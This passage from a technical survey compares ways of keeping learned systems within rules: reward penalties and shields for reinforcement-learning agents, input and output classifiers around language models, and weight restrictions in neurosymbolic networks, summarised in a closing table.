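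This is the same question as whether KBANN's units keep their meaning, except that here the meaning may be wrong from the start. The obvious remedy is to label the individual concepts, and a few labels may be enough. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that an architecture based on typical examples (prototypes) of each concept brought significant improvements with very few labels, including on driving data. Further training can bring the problem back. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) cites earlier work by Marconato and colleagues which found that shortcuts persist when a network learns a series of tasks, and that training has to rehearse the concepts explicitly. A layer could therefore always enforce a rule while the concepts in that rule gradually change meaning.

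### Shields and penalties for agents

For an agent that learns from reward, the counterpart of a logical loss is a penalty for unsafe states. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this form for comparison:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{next state is unsafe}\},$$

with λ = 1 in one version and 1,000 in another. The choice of λ determines which risks are worth taking. If a shortcut earns an extra 0.1 and causes an accident once in a hundred times, a penalty of 1 costs 0.01 on average and the agent learns to take the shortcut. A penalty of 1,000 costs 10 on average and makes the shortcut a bad choice, but without prior knowledge the agent must have accidents to find this out.

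A shield works at the output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a module that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. Some shields work with probabilities. If the agent would choose action a in situation s with probability π(a | s), the shielded probability is

$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s, a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

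Suppose an agent would drive on with probability 0.9 and brake with probability 0.1. If driving on is safe with probability 0.2 and braking is certainly safe, the shield lowers the probability of driving on to 0.64. The shield lowers it to zero only if driving on has no chance of being safe. In that case it stays at zero throughout training, whereas training on reward could gradually remove the braking rule in the agent's starting weights.

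*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two approaches in a small grid world with slippery lava, where the agent gained 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for touching the lava. The agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. Shielded agents had only a few accidents and reached a high reward early. When an opponent chased the agent, the unshielded version never learned to avoid the opponent.

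Checking only the next step can reveal a danger too late to avoid it. In one test by Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, the agent repeats its previous move with probability 0.3, whatever it chooses. Braking one cell before a pedestrian therefore fails 30 per cent of the time. Braking one cell earlier allows a second attempt, which reduces the chance of failure to 9 per cent. Ascari and colleagues therefore shield whole manoeuvres, such as "drive to the next junction", by estimating the probability that every step will be safe.

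On the larger of the two maps, a shield with safety estimates trained in advance brought violations close to zero. When the estimates were learned alongside the agent, the shielded agent committed 87 per cent fewer violations than an unshielded agent choosing among the same manoeuvres, and 83 per cent fewer than an agent whose penalty adjusted itself during training. Returns were comparable. However, the safety estimates are learned, so they can be wrong, and the experiments assume correct rules and noise-free sensors. This shield would also fail to react to a pedestrian whom the sensors miss.

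Shielding doesn't always reduce reward. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the shielded agent stayed safe throughout training and testing, and reached nearly the maximum reward in four environments. In a fifth, safety and reward conflicted. Two methods that put the safety constraint in the learning objective also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither reached the best reward in every environment.

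### Classifiers around language models

No formula over words can express "never give dangerous help", so checking a language model's output for it requires a learned classifier, which can make mistakes. Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from a written list of permitted and harmful kinds of content, the "constitution". Its developers used the list to generate artificial examples and trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the model's answer as the model writes it. If the policy changes, the developers can rewrite the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

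An answer may look harmless without the question it responds to, so the successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) judges answers in the context of the whole conversation. To save computation, light classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a heavier one. If the light check takes 1 unit of computation and the heavier check takes 100, and 2 per cent of exchanges go on to the heavier check, the system uses an average of 3 units per exchange instead of 100.

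The complete system needs a fortieth of the computation of the developers' baseline, a single classifier that reads every exchange in full. This comparison doesn't show how much computation the checks add to that of the language model. The system refused 0.05 per cent of production traffic. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals is at most 0.05 per cent. In more than 1,700 hours of adversarial testing, no attack obtained answers to all eight test questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. This is strong evidence of protection, but it doesn't measure the share of harmful requests that the system blocks.

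Fine-tuning the language model leaves a separate classifier unchanged, which is a clear advantage over refusals in the model's own weights. The newer system also includes linear probes, simple classifiers that typically read a model's internal activations. Fine-tuning can change those activations, as it shifted the keys of edited facts, so developers would probably have to retest the probes and perhaps retrain them.

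### Weights restricted throughout training

Rules in the weights can also come with a guarantee if training may never leave a permitted range. Take a KBANN unit for "B and C", with weights $w_B$ and $w_C$ and bias θ. After each step, the training program enforces

$$w_B < \theta, \qquad w_C < \theta, \qquad w_B + w_C > \theta.$$

As long as the inputs are exactly 0 or 1 and the unit has no other links, its output exceeds 0.5 only when both conditions hold. Weights of 4 and 4 with a bias of 6 satisfy this, and so do 5 and 3 with a bias of 5.5. Training can adjust the unit but can't turn "and" into something else. Logical Neural Networks, which IBM researchers proposed in 2020, apply restrictions of this kind to units that stand for logical operations, so that each operation keeps its normal meaning when its inputs are clearly true or false.

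A hard limit on the weights still lets them move, unlike freezing, but no amount of data can push them past it, as it could with a weight penalty. As with freezing, the guarantee covers only the restricted units, not the layers before and after them. Giunchiglia and colleagues mention methods that build rules into a network's weights or neurons but don't guarantee that the final output obeys them.

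For the traffic lights, the designer would have to restrict the whole path to the output. Suppose B's net input from the image can't exceed 5, and the strength of the inhibitory link from A is always at least 12. Whenever $p_A$ is 0.5 or more, B's net input is at most −1 and its output at most 0.27. The rule then holds for every image and every permitted setting of the weights. In practice this is almost an output layer, and it has the same weakness if A and B don't mean what their names suggest. Training also can't correct the rule if the designer was wrong.

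The table compares the positions. "Further training" includes training by somebody other than the designer.

| Position | Guarantee | What it assumes | Cost | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | None | Training has little reason to change or bypass the rule | Almost none when the network is in use | Can weaken, overwrite or bypass the rule |
| Penalty in the loss or reward | None | The weight of the penalty is suitable, and training covers the relevant cases | Memory and time in training, possibly distorted probabilities | Stops supporting the rule once the penalty is gone |
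| Output layer | The rule holds for every input | The outputs can express the rule, the labels mean what they should, and the layer stays in place | Preparation or solving time, sometimes accuracy | Leaves the rule intact but can change what the labels mean |
| Shield | Blocks actions that it rates as certainly unsafe | Correct rules, reliable sensors, and a good model or estimate of later risks | Computation, sometimes reward | Leaves fixed rules intact but can change learned safety estimates |
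| Classifier around a language model | None, only measured error rates | New requests resemble the training and test cases | Computation and some wrongful refusals | Leaves separate classifiers intact but may upset internal probes |
| Restricted weights | The restricted units keep their function | Inputs keep their meaning, and later layers use the units | The network can't correct a wrong rule | Preserves the function only if the new training enforces the same limits |
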